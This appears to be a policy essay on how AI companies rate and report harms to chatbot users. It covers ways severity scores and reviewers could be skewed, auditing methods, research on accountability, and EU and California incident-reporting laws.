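A company that classifies harm to its own users has reasons to prefer a low rating, because a high one may trigger a report to a regulator, strengthen a lawsuit or delay a product. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that only the people who make money from these safety systems are examining them.

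A company can manipulate a score without anyone lying about a case, most easily by moving the cut-off. On the review form for the invented case, the man's total is 7 or 8 out of 10, depending on how often he used cannabis, which nobody has established. Both totals count as high, but if the company moved the cut-off from 7 to 8, his classification would depend on that unknown. The company could also redefine an item, for instance by counting a hospital stay as severe only after three nights.

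If the company keeps dated versions of its rules, an auditor can detect these changes by applying last year's cut-off to this year's files and counting how many drop out. The company could also let an outsider set the cut-off before the company knows how many cases will exceed it.

With SPJ, the pressure falls on the reviewer. A manager might ask whether she is really sure, give the difficult files to a colleague who rarely rates anything as severe, or send her conclusion to somebody who hasn't read the transcript. She may also favour her employer without being asked, since forensic experts' scores drift towards the side they think has hired them. A review of 24 studies of bias in forensic psychiatry, which Hudon cites, found structured methods more promising than awareness of one's biases alone. But a structured method can't do much to keep a reviewer impartial if she is worried about her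 job.

Each lowered rating may come with a plausible explanation, so an auditor has to look for a pattern. Suppose senior staff changed 40 of the reviewers' ratings in a year and lowered 36 of them. If the reviewers were too cautious, the company should be able to show that those 36 users fared no worse than others with the lower rating. The override log would supply part of this evidence, provided it also covers changes made by managers.

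Lawsuits may discourage companies from keeping such records. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases rely on what OpenAI's reviewers allegedly recommended, and a cautious lawyer at another company might tell its reviewers to write less down. A regulator could prevent this by requiring companies to give a written reason for every decision not to refer.

### Accountability for process and for outcome

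Whether accountability improves judgment depends on its form. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experimental research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that people think more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience. The audience should be well informed, interested in accuracy and in how they reached their judgment, and entitled to ask. Its views should be unknown, because people tend to drift towards what they know the audience wants to hear. People who learn about the scrutiny only after committing themselves tend to defend what they have already decided.

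By these standards, it is a poor arrangement for a reviewer to answer only to her manager, because she can probably guess what the manager wants. It would be better if she knew from the start that an outside auditor may pick any of her files and question how she reached her rating.

The review also favours accountability for process over accountability for results. In one experiment it covers (Simonson and Staw, 1992), people could put more money into a product that had done badly after their first investment. They invested less when they expected others to judge how they decided than when they expected others to judge the results. Similarly, a company that expects blame for a bad outcome may keep defending a closed file when it should reopen it.

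Single outcomes are also a poor guide to a reviewer's skill. If a reviewer correctly gives 200 users a 2% risk each, about four of them will come to harm, and the chance that none do is less than 2% (0.98²⁰⁰). Nearly every good reviewer will therefore have a bad outcome on her record. If the company punishes her for it, she will probably start escalating everything.

Later evidence gives more support to judging people by outcomes. Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those who answered for the accuracy of their forecasts did better than those who answered for their reasoning, although accountability for reasoning led people to share more useful knowledge. Holding people accountable for both kept some of each advantage. Unlike incident reviewers, the forecasters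 had many questions and regularly learned the answers. A sensible compromise would be to judge a reviewer's individual decisions by her reasoning and to compare her ratings with outcomes only over several hundred files.

### What companies have to report

According to Van Dort, OpenAI didn't break Canadian law by not telling the police about the account, and wouldn't have broken American law either. The US Stored Communications Act allows a provider to disclose messages in an emergency but doesn't require it to. The judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases found that OpenAI hadn't shown that this Act covers ChatGPT. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to inform the authorities when they suspect a serious threat to life or safety, but it may not cover private conversations with a chatbot.

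Separate laws require companies to report certain AI incidents. In California, SB 53 covers the most advanced models and SB 243 covers companion chatbots.

| Law | What the company must report | When | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | Within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and disruption of infrastructure | Originally due from August 2026, but EU institutions have moved to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 or later |
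| EU AI Act, Article 55, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, such as a catastrophic harm or a loss of control over a model that injures someone | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
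| California SB 243 | The number of times the chatbot referred users to crisis services, and the operator's procedures for suicidal users | Every year | In force since January 2026; reports begin in July 2027 |

None of these laws requires a severity score or an SPJ assessment. They define categories and leave the company to decide, at least at first, whether an incident fits one. Many harms to chatbot users won't fit any of them. A general-purpose chatbot isn't usually a high-risk system under the European Act. SB 53 counts a harm as catastrophic only if more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or the damage exceeds $1 billion. Tumbler Ridge, where fewer than 50 people were killed or injured, falls below the casualty threshold.

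Child protection works differently because American law requires providers to report child exploitation material to a national centre once they know about it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026. Van Dort proposes a similar tipline for threats of violence, where outside experts, rather than the company, would make the final decision on whether to involve the police. The experts could also compare cases from many providers. But a violent story, unlike an image of child exploitation, usually isn't illegal in itself, so somebody would still have to judge what the user meant. Van Dort accepts that a reporting law might not have resolved a case like Tumbler Ridge, where an imminent threat was not clear.

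The company would still decide which conversations to send. An incident that it rates just below "serious" never reaches a regulator, so an auditor who examines only the reported incidents will miss the decisions most likely to be wrong. The auditor should also draw a random sample of cases just below that threshold and have someone outside the company re-rate them without seeing the first rating.
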